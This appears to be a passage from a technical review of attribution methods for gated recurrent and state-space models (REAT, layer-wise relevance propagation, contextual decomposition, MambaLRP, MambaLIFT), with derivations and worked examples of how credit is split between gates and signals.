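$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Bigr) \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

Each word's contribution is its update to the cell state, $i_t \odot g_t$, multiplied by every later forget gate. After two forget gates of 0.5, a quarter of the update is left.

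This formula is exact for the memory, but the logit depends on $\tanh(c_T)$, and the tanh of a sum isn't the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and Szlam add the surviving contributions in reading order and credit each word with the change in tanh when its contribution joins the total. The order matters because tanh flattens out. If two words each contribute 1 to the same coordinate of $c_T$, the earlier word gets 0.76 and the later one 0.20. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) later averaged over all orders for quantities that have no natural order. Averaging in this example would give each word 0.48.

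To test the correction, Murdoch and Szlam built a very simple classifier from the scores. They scored short phrases by multiplying the words' factors, which is the same as adding their logarithms, and averaged the result over every occurrence of the phrase. The classifier finds the highest-ranked phrase in a text and returns that phrase's class. For WikiMovies, a set of questions about films, they adapted the procedure by using phrases that end in a possible answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

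| Test set | Original LSTM | Phrases from corrected scores | Phrases from uncorrected scores | Phrases from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.3 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Film-review sentences | 87.3 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 68.0 |
| WikiMovies questions | 80.1 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 57.4 |

The correction helped on Yelp, where reviews average 160 words, but not on single sentences. This fits the explanation, since a longer text gives the network more chances to forget. But it is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because the test measures how often the phrases predict the true label.

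Some of the classifier's errors also point to a problem that forget gates don't solve. One reviewer called a film's premise a great subject for a movie, then complained that Hollywood had squandered it. The LSTM correctly labelled the review negative, but the phrase classifier found "is a great" and labelled it positive.

### REAT

Du and colleagues generalised the correction in a method called REAT. It assumes that the hidden state follows the rule

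$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t$$

where $a_t$ is the share of the old state that the network keeps, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, and $\tilde h_t$ is the new evidence at step $t$. The word score is the new evidence times the share of it that survives to the end:

$$R_t = W_c\Bigl[(h_t - a_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} a_k\Bigr]$$

For a phrase from word $q$ to word $r$, they give a separate formula:

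$$S(A) = W_c\Bigl[\Bigl(h_r - \prod_{j=q}^{r} a_j \odot h_{q-1}\Bigr) \odot \prod_{k=r+1}^{T} a_k\Bigr]$$

One forward pass supplies all the numbers.

A GRU follows the rule exactly, with $a_t = u_t$ and $\tilde h_t = (1-u_t) \odot g_t$. Since one gate controls both keeping and writing, and the candidate $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1, a word that writes a large value into a coordinate must also erase much of the old value. For example, a word can write 0.6 only if the gate keeps at most 0.4 of the old value.

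An LSTM fits the rule only approximately. Du and colleagues treat $c_t$ as roughly $h_t / o_t$, which ignores the tanh, and get

$$a_t = \frac{f_t \odot o_t}{o_{t-1}}$$

The ratio of output gates can push this above 1. If the forget gate is 0.8 and the output gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9, $a_t$ is 7.2, which can't be a share of anything. The damage is smaller than it looks, because most of the output gates cancel when the ratios are multiplied together. Write $Q_t$ for the product of all forget gates after step $t$. Substituting $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ then turns the REAT score for an LSTM into

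$$R_t = W_c\bigl[o_T \odot (Q_t \odot \tanh(c_t) - Q_{t-1} \odot \tanh(c_{t-1}))\bigr]$$

The logarithm of the corrected 2017 score is

$$W_c\bigl[o_T \odot (\tanh(Q_t \odot c_t) - \tanh(Q_{t-1} \odot c_{t-1}))\bigr]$$

The two methods differ only in whether they apply the forgetting before or after the tanh. They nearly agree for small memory values, but if a coordinate holds 2 after the first word and a quarter of that survives, REAT gives the word a score of 0.24 and the 2017 method gives it 0.46. The network applies the forgetting before the final tanh, so the 2017 method follows its computation more closely. Du and colleagues did not include that method among their five baselines.

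For a bidirectional GRU, REAT scores the phrase in each direction and adds the two results. In the right-to-left network, only the words before a phrase in the text can erase its evidence.

### Why the scores always add up

Let $P_t$ be the product of all the factors after step $t$, so that $P_T = 1$ and $a_t \odot P_t = P_{t-1}$. The word score becomes a difference between two neighbouring terms:

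$$R_t = W_c\bigl[P_t \odot h_t - P_{t-1} \odot h_{t-1}\bigr]$$

Adding these from $q$ to $r$ cancels everything in between:

$$\sum_{t=q}^{r} R_t = W_c\bigl[P_r \odot h_r - P_{q-1} \odot h_{q-1}\bigr]$$

Since $P_{q-1}$ is $P_r$ times the factors from $q$ to $r$, the right-hand side is REAT's phrase formula. REAT's phrase score is therefore a summed phrase score for both GRUs and LSTMs.

This changes how to read the comparison with other methods. Du and colleagues present phrase scoring as an advantage over methods that can only add up word scores. In one of their examples, an LSTM classifies a review as negative when it says a film "does n't serve up" many laughs. REAT counts "does" as evidence against that classification and the whole phrase as strong evidence for it. By the identity above, the scores of the other three words must outweigh the score of "does". REAT also does better than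 the baselines in tests that delete whole sentences, but that advantage must come from its word scores.

Those word scores do reflect some interactions. When "not" changes what the network adds to its state at "good", REAT attributes that whole effect to "good", so the phrase score includes it only if the phrase contains "good".

Setting $q = 1$ and $r = T$ gives the total for the whole text:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t = W_c\bigl[h_T - P_0 \odot h_0\bigr] = W_c h_T = z_c$$

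The proof requires $h_0 = 0$ but holds for any factors $a_t$, even random ones. Setting them all to 1 gives the naive scores, and setting them all to 0 gives the entire logit to the last word. The scores add up to the logit in every case, so completeness is no evidence that the update gate, or the LSTM's ratio, is the right choice.

If the network has a trained starting state, as the GRU in Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's study did, the word scores alone don't add up to the total, because the term $W_c(P_0 \odot h_0)$ belongs to no word.

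### A worked example: "brilliant cast wasted"

As an example, a GRU processes the three-word review "brilliant cast wasted". It has a single state coordinate and $W_c = 1$, so its final state is the logit for "positive".

| Word | Share of old state kept | New evidence written | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | none to keep | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "cast" | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| "wasted" | 0.25 | −0.6 | −0.4075 |

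Three choices of $a_t$ give three sets of scores.

| Text | Naive ($a_t = 1$) | REAT ($a_t = u_t$) | All to the last word ($a_t = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0 |
| "cast" | −0.03 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| "wasted" | −1.1775 | −0.6 | −0.4075 |
| "brilliant cast" (sum) | 0.77 | 0.1925 | 0 |
| Whole review (sum) | −0.4075 | −0.4075 | −0.4075 |

REAT looks like an improvement. Only a quarter of the 0.77 remains after the last step, and REAT credits the phrase with that quarter. It also gives "cast" a small positive score for the 0.05 it added, while the naive method gives it a negative score because the state lost 0.08 at the same step.

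Now delete "brilliant cast" and run the network on "wasted" alone. Suppose the network then writes only −0.2, because wasting a brilliant cast is a worse fault than "wasted" suggests by itself. The logit without the phrase is −0.2, so the deletion effect is

$$-0.4075 - (-0.2) = -0.2075$$

The phrase lowered the logit, but its REAT score is positive and almost the same size. The score correctly measures the 0.1925 of the phrase's evidence that reaches the end. It leaves out the extra −0.4 that the phrase caused at "wasted", which REAT attributes to "wasted" instead.

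The gap has a general form. If a method's scores add up to the logit on both texts, and $R'_t$ is the score of word $t$ once the phrase $A$ is gone, then

$$f(F) - f(F \setminus A) = \sum_{t \in A} R_t + \sum_{t \notin A} (R_t - R'_t)$$

The last sum is how much the phrase changes the scores of all the other words. Computing it takes more than one run, because a single run doesn't produce $R'_t$.

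A better estimate of $a_3$, the share kept, would not help. The method always gives the phrase a score of $0.77 \times a_3$, so matching the deletion effect would require $a_3 = -0.27$, but a gate cannot be negative.

In a left-to-right network, $h_r$ doesn't depend on anything after word $r$. The naive score of a phrase from word $q$ to word $r$, $W_c(h_r - h_{q-1})$, is therefore exactly how much the phrase would change the logit if the text ended right after it. This is the stand-alone effect for a phrase at the start of the text, here 0.77, and the deletion effect for a phrase at the end. For "wasted", the deletion effect is −0.4075 − 0.77 = −1.1775. REAT's score of −0.6 leaves out the 0.5775 by which "wasted" reduced the earlier praise's contribution to the logit.

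REAT's score of 0.1925 for "brilliant cast" matches neither the phrase's stand-alone effect nor its deletion effect. It also differs from the phrase's Shapley value, which is the average of those two effects, 0.28, when "brilliant cast" and "wasted" are treated as two players.

Treating the gates as constants therefore hides three effects a phrase can have: it can make the network erase earlier information, change what the network writes at later words, and change how much the network erases at those words. A REAT score measures only how much of the evidence written during the phrase is still in the final state.

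### How much trained networks depend on their gates

The numbers for "brilliant cast wasted" are invented, so they don't show whether trained networks behave this way. Murdoch and colleagues describe gates as "a vehicle for modeling interactions between variables" and criticise word-based scores, including the 2017 cell decomposition, for ignoring those interactions.

Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, tested how much an LSTM relies on its gates to use context. They retrained LSTMs with a simpler candidate that depended only on the current word, so that earlier words could affect the memory only through the gates. On a standard language-modelling test, the medium-sized model's perplexity, an error measure for next-word prediction, improved from 83.9 to 80.5. Without gates and memory, it rose to 140.9. Results for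 English–German translation were similar. These models use context mainly through their gates, which REAT treats as constants.

Another of their variants also computed the gates from the current word alone, so a phrase could not change what the network wrote or erased at later words. Even so, the medium language model's perplexity was 83.3, about the same as the standard LSTM's, though in the large model it rose from 78.8 to 82.9. So the influence of earlier words on later gates is not always essential, and the error from ignoring it in a sum may often be small. But these models were retrained without that influence, and an ordinary LSTM may depend on it more.

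The evidence for sentiment is more direct. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how a preceding word changed their GRU's response to 200 strongly positive or negative words. "The" made almost no difference. "Extremely" strengthened the response to both kinds, while "not" made the response to positive words more negative and the response to negative words more positive. When they removed the few directions in the hidden state that carried these effects, the network could no longer handle context but still kept a running total of positive and negative words. LSTMs trained on the same task behaved much like the GRU.

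In a GRU trained on an artificial language, "not" and "extremely" moved the hidden state in directions other than the one that determines the output. REAT measures evidence only along that one direction, so it could give either word a score near zero, even though "not" reverses the effect of the words that follow.

These effects are local, since the state of the GRU trained on Yelp returned to normal within 5 to 10 steps after "not" or "extremely". Extending a phrase by a few words to the right should therefore capture most of its influence on how the network processes later words, at least in a network like this one. Shuffling the words of each review lowered accuracy by only about 4%, so word order doesn't decide the prediction for most reviews.

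### The same algebra in newer models

Mamba and related models have brought these decompositions back. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) unrolls Mamba's memory into the same kind of sum, with each token's contribution multiplied by all the later keep factors. The sum is not quite exact, because Mamba mixes neighbouring tokens and applies a nonlinear function to them before they enter the memory. An exact version required retraining the model without that function.

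On a copying task, where the correct source of every output token is known, the method's best variant scored 0.98 out of 1 on Mamba-2 at ranking the true source above other tokens, against 0.79 for an older method. So fixed-gate scores can be good at finding where information came from. But that variant measures the length of each contribution, which has no sign, so the result doesn't show whether such scores get the direction of a phrase's effect right.

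In *READ*, a study of video models, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) cite REAT and use a similar decomposition, which they describe as exact within each layer once the input-dependent coefficients are fixed. To test the gates, they processed one video clip with gates taken from another. Replacing only the output gate made the model predict the other clip's class in 88% of pairs on one dataset and 92% on a second, while replacing the coefficients that control the memory did so in at most 2%.

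Trędowicz and colleagues take this as support for their method, since it keeps the decisive gate as a fixed multiplier. A less favourable reading is that the method credits only the content that passes through the gate, even though the parts of the input that set the gate may decide the prediction. The experiment used 40 pairs of clips per dataset and a single architecture, and the percentages may not hold for text.

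*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a language model, one on the original prompt and one with chosen tokens masked, so that it doesn't have to treat the gates as constant. It gives each change in a gate its own share of the change in the output and traces that share back to the masked tokens. In Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with a gated memory, the token scores add up to the measured difference between the two runs.

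If the masked tokens are exactly the phrase being scored, that total is the phrase's deletion effect, measured by masking the phrase instead of removing it. For "brilliant cast wasted", "wasted" would write only −0.2 in the comparison run, and the method would assign the missing −0.4 to "brilliant cast". If the method masks the whole prompt instead, the total is still correct, but each phrase's score depends on how the method divides each product between the gate and the signal it multiplies.

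## Dividing credit between a gate and the signal it controls

When a gate multiplies a signal, any method that scores words has to divide the credit for the product between the two. REAT gives all of it to the signal. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produced the scores for "not good", does not specify the split, and researchers have tried several rules.

### Passing the output backwards

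LRP runs the network once as usual, then works backwards from the chosen logit, whose value is the starting amount of *relevance*. At each layer, LRP divides each output's relevance among the inputs that produced it, keeping the total the same, until it reaches the words.

For a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

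Each input's share of the relevance is proportional to what it added to the sum. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. The bias $b_j$ also receives a share, which is not attributed to any word. An activation function such as tanh passes its relevance back unchanged.

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, explains the rule with a person who has two part-time jobs. LRP divides her income after tax in the same proportions as her income before tax. Suppose the jobs pay 40,000 and 20,000, and she pays no tax on the first 30,000 and 40% on the rest. She takes home 48,000, of which LRP attributes 32,000 to the first job and 16,000 to the second. But giving up the second job would cost her only 12,000, because she pays 40% tax on all 20,000. LRP's shares therefore add up to the total, but they don't measure how much the total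 would fall if one input were deleted.

### Four ways to split a product

The linear rule doesn't cover a product $z_j = z_g z_s$ of a gate and a signal, because the two factors aren't separate terms in a sum. Arras and colleagues compared four rules for products in their 2019 evaluation. The table shows how each rule divides the relevance when the gate is 0.8, the signal is −0.5, and the relevance equals their product, −0.4.

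| Rule | Gate's share of $R_j$ | Gate receives | Signal receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | $0$ | 0 | −0.40 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}$ | −1.07 | +0.67 |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}$ | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Half each | $\frac12$ | −0.20 | −0.20 |

All four rules conserve the total. The proportional rule gives the negative signal a positive score, because it divides by the sum of the two factors even though the network multiplies them. When the factors nearly cancel, the scores become very large. Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabilising constant from 0.001 to 0.2 for this rule in their sentiment experiments.

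Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed the signal-takes-all rule in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. They reasoned that the gate has already scaled the signal in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so little relevance reaches the product.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add a mathematical argument for giving the signal all the credit. They approximate the product of gate and signal by a Taylor expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the signal must be zero at that point, while the gate can keep its actual value. The gate's first-order term is then zero, so the gate receives no credit. The argument is exact only if the signal passes through a linear function or a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero)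 instead of tanh.

The rule therefore compares the actual product with one in which the signal is absent but the gate is already set. This makes sense if the gate is a fixed part of the network, but in an LSTM the gate's value depends on the words in the text.

If an LSTM's candidate depends only on the current word, the rule reduces to the previous section's method of multiplying each word's update by the later forget gates. In a standard LSTM, the candidate also depends on the previous hidden state, and LRP passes part of the candidate's relevance back to that state. Unlike REAT, LRP can therefore credit earlier words for their contribution to later updates.

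### A test with known answers

To test which rule gives correct scores, Arras and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic. Each input sequence contains random numbers, two of which, $n_a$ and $n_b$, are in a separate input slot that marks them as relevant. The network must output $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other. The numbers have absolute values between 0.5 and 1, and can be positive or negative in the addition task but only positive in the subtraction task.

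For each task, the researchers trained 50 LSTMs, each with one hidden unit and 17 learnable parameters, on sequences of 4 to 10 numbers. All reached a mean squared error below 0.0001. They then scored every position in 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 numbers.

Correct scores should rise with both numbers in the addition task, and rise with $n_a$ but fall with $n_b$ in the subtraction task. All other positions should score zero. The table gives the correlation of each score with its number, and the two positions' share of all relevance, ignoring signs. Figures are percentages averaged over the 50 networks. Contextual decomposition, one of the methods compared, splits the hidden state into a part due to the chosen words and a remainder.

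| Method | Addition: $n_a$ | $n_b$ | Share | Subtraction: $n_a$ | $n_b$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 99.995 | 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient times input | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.997 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, half each | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
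| LRP, absolute | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Four methods recover the numbers on addition, but only two of them also recover the numbers on subtraction. Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the numbers, so the network has to store which one came first. Arras and colleagues expect it to use its gates for this.

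On subtraction, the absolute and proportional rules do no better than equal scores at every position, which would put about 15% of the relevance on the two correct positions. Occlusion does only a little better, at 25.4%. Arras and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks had always seen two relevant numbers in training and gave unreliable outputs when one was missing. They attribute contextual decomposition's errors to saturated gates, which its linear approximations describe poorly. Its results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for the first number, compared with 3.5 for signal-takes-all.

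Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. The correct answer is the sum or difference of two numbers, so there is no interaction whose credit must be divided between them. A method can therefore pass by tracing each number through the gates, without crediting any input for setting a gate.

Signal-takes-all may also succeed because the networks are so small. The chapter by Arras and colleagues reports that its results get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, perhaps because the network then also stores the numbers in its gates. The same can happen on addition if all the numbers are positive. The rule does well when the numbers pass through the candidate, which the design of the test encourages.

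On real text, signal-takes-all again did far better than the other three rules. In the film-review experiment, the researchers deleted up to three words from correctly classified sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much accuracy fell. They scaled the results so that random deletion scored 0 and deletion guided by occlusion of the class probability scored 100. Signal-takes-all scored 97, the proportional rule 15, the absolute rule −1 and the half rule −3. Gradient times input, which had nearly matched signal-takes-all on arithmetic, scored only 66.

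*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (Poerner, Schütze and Roth, 2018) also gives gates no relevance, citing earlier evidence that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when gates receive some of the relevance.

### The sum for "not good"

The average scores of 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word also come from the signal-takes-all rule. They sum to 1.1, roughly the logit for "negative", so the evidence for this class outweighed the evidence against it.

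The sum doesn't measure how negative the phrase is compared with others. For 1,745 phrases of the type "not very good", the averages were 2.74, −0.34 and −2.00, which add up to 0.40. This doesn't show that the model treats "not very good" as milder criticism than "not good", because the predicted class also depends on the other four logits, and the researchers selected the two sets of phrases by different criteria.

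The 2.5 for "not" includes part of its interaction with "good", so it isn't the effect of the negation alone. The model labelled each of these negations neutral when it stood by itself. In the 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues had already noticed that the sign of a negation's score depends on the words after it. "Not" and "n't" counted towards "very negative" before "funny" or "good", and against it before "waste" or "horrible". This doesn't matter when the sum covers both words, but it would be wrong to use the 2.5 as the score for "not" in other phrases.

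Hao found another case where a phrase's sum looks different from its main word's score. An LSTM language model had to choose between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" or "are" after "The keys on the table". Hao applied LRP to the difference between the two logits and added up the scores of words with the same grammatical role. A line fitted to the results was

$$R(\text{the} + \text{noun}) = 0.287\,R(\text{noun}) + 0.642$$

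So adding "the" shrinks a large noun score to roughly 30% of its size. In 22% of cases, the noun's score was between −2.235 and 0, where the line predicts a positive sum for the phrase.

This is odd, because "the" carries no information about number. Hao interprets it to mean that the network uses "the" to adjust the noun's contribution and sometimes to correct it. LRP might instead be dividing shared credit unhelpfully between neighbouring words. Deleting the phrases would help distinguish these explanations, but Hao reports only LRP scores.

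### Words that act through a gate

Some words matter mainly because they change how much of the signal from other words gets through. The signal-takes-all rule never passes relevance back through a gate, so it gives a word no credit for this effect.

The review "brilliant cast wasted" shows how much can depend on this. In that example, "wasted" wrote −0.6 to the state after "brilliant cast" but only −0.2 on its own, and the deletion effect of "brilliant cast" was −0.21. There are two ways the network could have produced the extra −0.4:

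- **Through the candidate.** The gate lets three quarters of the candidate through in both cases, but the earlier state makes the candidate itself more negative. LRP then traces −0.45 of what "wasted" wrote back to "brilliant cast". With the 0.19 that survives from the phrase's own evidence, the phrase scores −0.26.
- **Through the gate.** The candidate is −0.8 in both cases, but the gate lets three quarters of it through after "brilliant cast" and only one quarter otherwise. LRP traces none of this back, and the phrase scores +0.19, the same as with REAT.

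The network's outputs are the same in both cases, whether the phrase is present or absent, but the sign of the summed score depends on the interaction's route through the network.

The 2017 argument that the gate has already acted in the forward pass explains why the signal's score has a sensible size, but not why the word that set the gate should get no credit. A better reply to this objection is that in a standard LSTM the gates and the candidate depend on the same previous state, so a word that changes the gates will often change the candidate too, and can get some credit that way. The negation scores that change sign with the next word suggest that this happens.

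Arras and colleagues give an example where the reply fails. They trained an LSTM to predict an agent's total reward in a simple game from a record of its moves. Coins count only after the agent picks up a moneybag. The network stored the moneybag event and used it to open the input gate for later coins. Signal-takes-all gave the moneybag no relevance, although the agent would have earned nothing without it. The proportional and half rules gave relevance to both the moneybag and the moves that led to it.

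In this LSTM, the researchers had cut the candidate's connection to earlier states, so the gate was the only route. They show the result only for individual games, without averages. Still, the two rules that failed on arithmetic can find an event that the winning rule misses. The choice of rule hardly affects the sum over the moneybag and all the coins, since each rule approximately conserves the total, but it determines whether the moneybag's own score is zero.

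### From LSTMs to Mamba

The same choice comes up in transformers, where attention weights multiply the vectors that carry content between tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of LRP. One treats the attention weights as constants, which amounts to signal-takes-all. The other, AttnLRP, gives half the relevance to the attention weights and passes it back to the vectors that determined them. In its developers' own evaluation, AttnLRP did better than the first version.

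Mamba models are closer to LSTMs. Their memory follows

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ all depend on the input and play roughly the parts of the forget, input and output gates. A further gate then multiplies $y_t$.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from gradient times input and looked for the operations where the total relevance changes. They found three and repaired each one:

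1. **The SiLU activation**, $x\,\sigma(x)$, is itself a product of a signal and a gate. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.
2. **The memory** breaks conservation because its coefficients depend on the input. MambaLRP treats $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants.
3. **The gate after the memory** doubles the relevance, because gradient times input credits both factors with the full product. MambaLRP gives half to each.

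The doubling is the same error that gave a sum of 3 for "not good" in the toy model. The first two repairs are signal-takes-all rules, so a token that acts only by changing the memory's coefficients still gets no credit along that path.

To test the scores, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed tokens step by step, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. They recorded the model's logit after each removal and took the difference between the areas under the two curves, so a larger number is better. On film-review sentences with the smallest model, MambaLRP scored 1.978, integrated gradients 0.857 and gradient times input 0.078. Without the memory repair, MambaLRP's score fell to 0.577.

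For the gate after the memory, splitting the credit equally beat giving it all to the signal by 1.978 to 1.577, the reverse of the LSTM result. Giving it all to the signal also did worse than leaving the credit doubled, which scored 1.721. This can happen because the test uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't directly penalise totals that are too large. For the same reason, the test is weak evidence of whether the scores can be added.

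### Letting the gate start from a reference value

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, return to the credit that MambaLRP withholds from the memory's coefficients. Their method compares two runs, one on the actual input and one on a reference input, and explains the difference between the logits. If a gate changes from $g^0$ to $g$ and a signal from $s^0$ to $s$, with $\Delta g$ and $\Delta s$ as the changes, the shares are

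$$R_g = s^0 \Delta g + \tfrac12 \Delta g\,\Delta s, \qquad R_s = g^0 \Delta s + \tfrac12 \Delta g\,\Delta s$$

Each factor gets the effect of its own change plus half of the interaction. This sum is the factor's Shapley value for the single product, though not for the whole network. When the memory update multiplies three changing factors, each factor also gets a third of the three-way interaction.

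The older rules are special cases of the formula when the signal is zero in the reference run. The signal gets all the credit if the gate has the same value in both runs, and each factor gets half if the gate is also zero in the reference run. An LSTM gate with no bias is 0.5 when its input is zero. With 0.5 as the reference value, the gate of 0.8 gets −0.075 and the signal of −0.5 gets −0.325, which is closer to signal-takes-all than to half each. Mamba's gate after the memory uses SiLU, which is zero when its input is zero. This may be why the half rule suits Mamba's gate better than an LSTM's.

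Kakati and Puhan tested the method on a version of the image classifier VMamba without that final gate. VMamba has many biases and other additive constants that absorb relevance, and MambaLRP's scores missed the logit by a median of 31% on the smaller model and 19% on the larger one. MambaLIFT matched its own target almost exactly, because constants cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. But the two methods explain different quantities, so these errors don't show which one is more faithful.

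In a removal test that replaced pixels with the average colour in 1,000 images, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 against MambaLRP's 3.88 on the smaller model, and 3.81 against 3.72 on the larger one. Blurring the pixels instead removed most of this advantage. The choice of reference had a larger effect on the pixel scores themselves. Pixel rankings from a black reference and an average-colour reference had a correlation of only 0.11, although both sets of scores added up correctly.

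Neither paper compares the summed score of a span of text with the effect of removing that span. MambaLIFT's experiments don't use text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text and checked whether the highest-scoring tokens pointed to it, which tests the location of the scores but not their sum.

Kakati and Puhan did, however, run a similar check on parts of the network. They reset one mechanism at a time to its value in the reference run and compared the change in the logit with the relevance MambaLIFT had given that mechanism. With noise images as references, the correlation was 0.29 for the content entering the memory and −0.09 for the coefficients that act as gates. So although MambaLIFT gives gates a share of the credit, the size of that share was almost unrelated in this experiment to the effect of resetting them. Resetting a whole memory branch also changed the logit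 by a different amount than the sum of the changes from resetting its parts separately, with a gap of 0.54 to 0.93.

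## Scoring a whole phrase without adding up its words

A direct phrase score treats the phrase as one unit, so it doesn't divide the joint effect of "not" and "good" between the two words. It still needs a rule for interactions between the phrase and the rest of the text. The simplest direct scores are the deletion effect and the stand-alone effect, which each take two runs of the model. Researchers built more elaborate methods because removing or isolating a phrase can leave text unlike the model's training data, and because they wanted to see how a network combines phrases.

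### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues designed contextual decomposition for LSTMs. It computes a phrase's score during one run on the full text, by splitting every state of the network into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

The $\beta$ part is meant to hold what comes from the phrase alone, while the $\gamma$ part holds everything else, including interactions between the phrase and its context. The logit is linear in the final state, so it splits the same way, and $W_c\beta_T$ is the phrase's score.

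Both parts start at zero. At each word, the method takes four steps:

1. **Linearise the gates.** The input to a gate is a sum of contributions from the current word, the phrase part of the previous state, the remainder of that state, and the bias. The method writes the gate's value as a sum of one number for each contribution. It adds the contributions one at a time, records how much the gate changes at each addition, and averages over the possible orders. The bias always goes first, because this worked better in practice.
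2. **Expand the products.** Each gate is now a sum, and so is the signal it multiplies, so their product becomes a sum of cross-terms.
3. **Assign the cross-terms.** A term goes to the phrase if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. All other terms go to the remainder, including the product of two biases.
4. **Split the new memory.** The method divides $\tanh(c_t)$ between the two parts by the same averaging, then multiplies both parts by the whole output gate. Murdoch and colleagues also tried splitting the output gate, but this didn't improve the results.

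For two contributions without a bias, the averaging in step 1 is

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr]$$

This is the Shapley value of $y_1$ for that one activation function.

### One gate product in numbers

In this example, an LSTM reads the text "not good", and the phrase to be scored is "good". At the step for "good", the input gate for one coordinate of the LSTM's memory might receive 1 from the word, 1 from the previous state, which "not" produced, and 0 from its bias. The candidate might receive 1 from the word, −2 from the previous state and 0.2 from its bias. The gate is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ and the candidate is $\tanh(-0.8) = -0.664$, so the network adds their product, −0.585, to that coordinate.

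Linearising splits the gate into 0.190 for "good", 0.190 for "not" and 0.5 for the bias, and the candidate into 0.460, −1.321 and 0.197, in the same order. Multiplying the two sums gives nine products, with the phrase's terms in bold.

| | Candidate: "good" | Candidate: "not" | Candidate: bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: "good" | **0.087** | −0.252 | **0.038** |
| Gate: "not" | 0.087 | −0.252 | 0.038 |
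| Gate: bias | **0.230** | −0.660 | 0.099 |

Contextual decomposition assigns 0.355 to the phrase "good" and −0.940 to the remainder. It therefore scores "good" as positive, although the network produces a negative number when it processes the word.

The phrase "not good" scores −0.684, the sum of all the terms except the product of the two biases. Scored separately, "not" gets −0.874 and "good" gets 0.355, which add up to −0.520. The difference of −0.164 is the sum of the two cross-terms that pair "not" with "good". Murdoch and colleagues measured negation this way, by subtracting the scores of the negation and of the phrase it negates from the score of the whole phrase.

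The score of 0.355 for "good" differs from both direct measurements for this product. If the previous state contributes nothing, as when "good" stands alone, the word adds 0.511. Removing "good" while keeping "not" changes the product by 0.107. Like the stand-alone measurement, the method discards the cross-terms with "not". But "not" still influences the score, because the linearised numbers for "good" are averaged over different orders, and "not" comes first in some of them.

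One call takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and each phrase needs its own call. The method also needs access to the network's internal states and a separate rule for every type of layer. On the subtraction task described earlier, it failed to recover the correct scores.

### Which cross-terms belong to the phrase

Step 3 is a convention, and Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) varied it in *Analysing Neural Language Models*. With the current word merged into the phrase part, expanding the forget and input gates gives 15 cross-terms, and the original method assigns 5 of them to the phrase. They considered this too strict for grammar. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb's form depends on "boys", but the words in between affect when that information should be used. The original rule leaves the phrase's information out of the phrase part whenever a gate set by those other words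 lets it through.

They therefore also credited the phrase with the terms in which its signal passes through a gate set by the context. Following the signal-takes-all rule from layer-wise relevance propagation, they left out the reverse case, where the phrase sets the gate and the context supplies the signal. They also added the product of two biases when the current word is in the phrase. With the numbers in the table, the score for "good" rises from 0.355 to 0.541.

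Jumelet and colleagues also criticised the fixed position of the bias, because it makes the bias's contribution independent of the size of the other terms. They averaged over all orders of the terms instead, which changed their numbers but not their conclusions.

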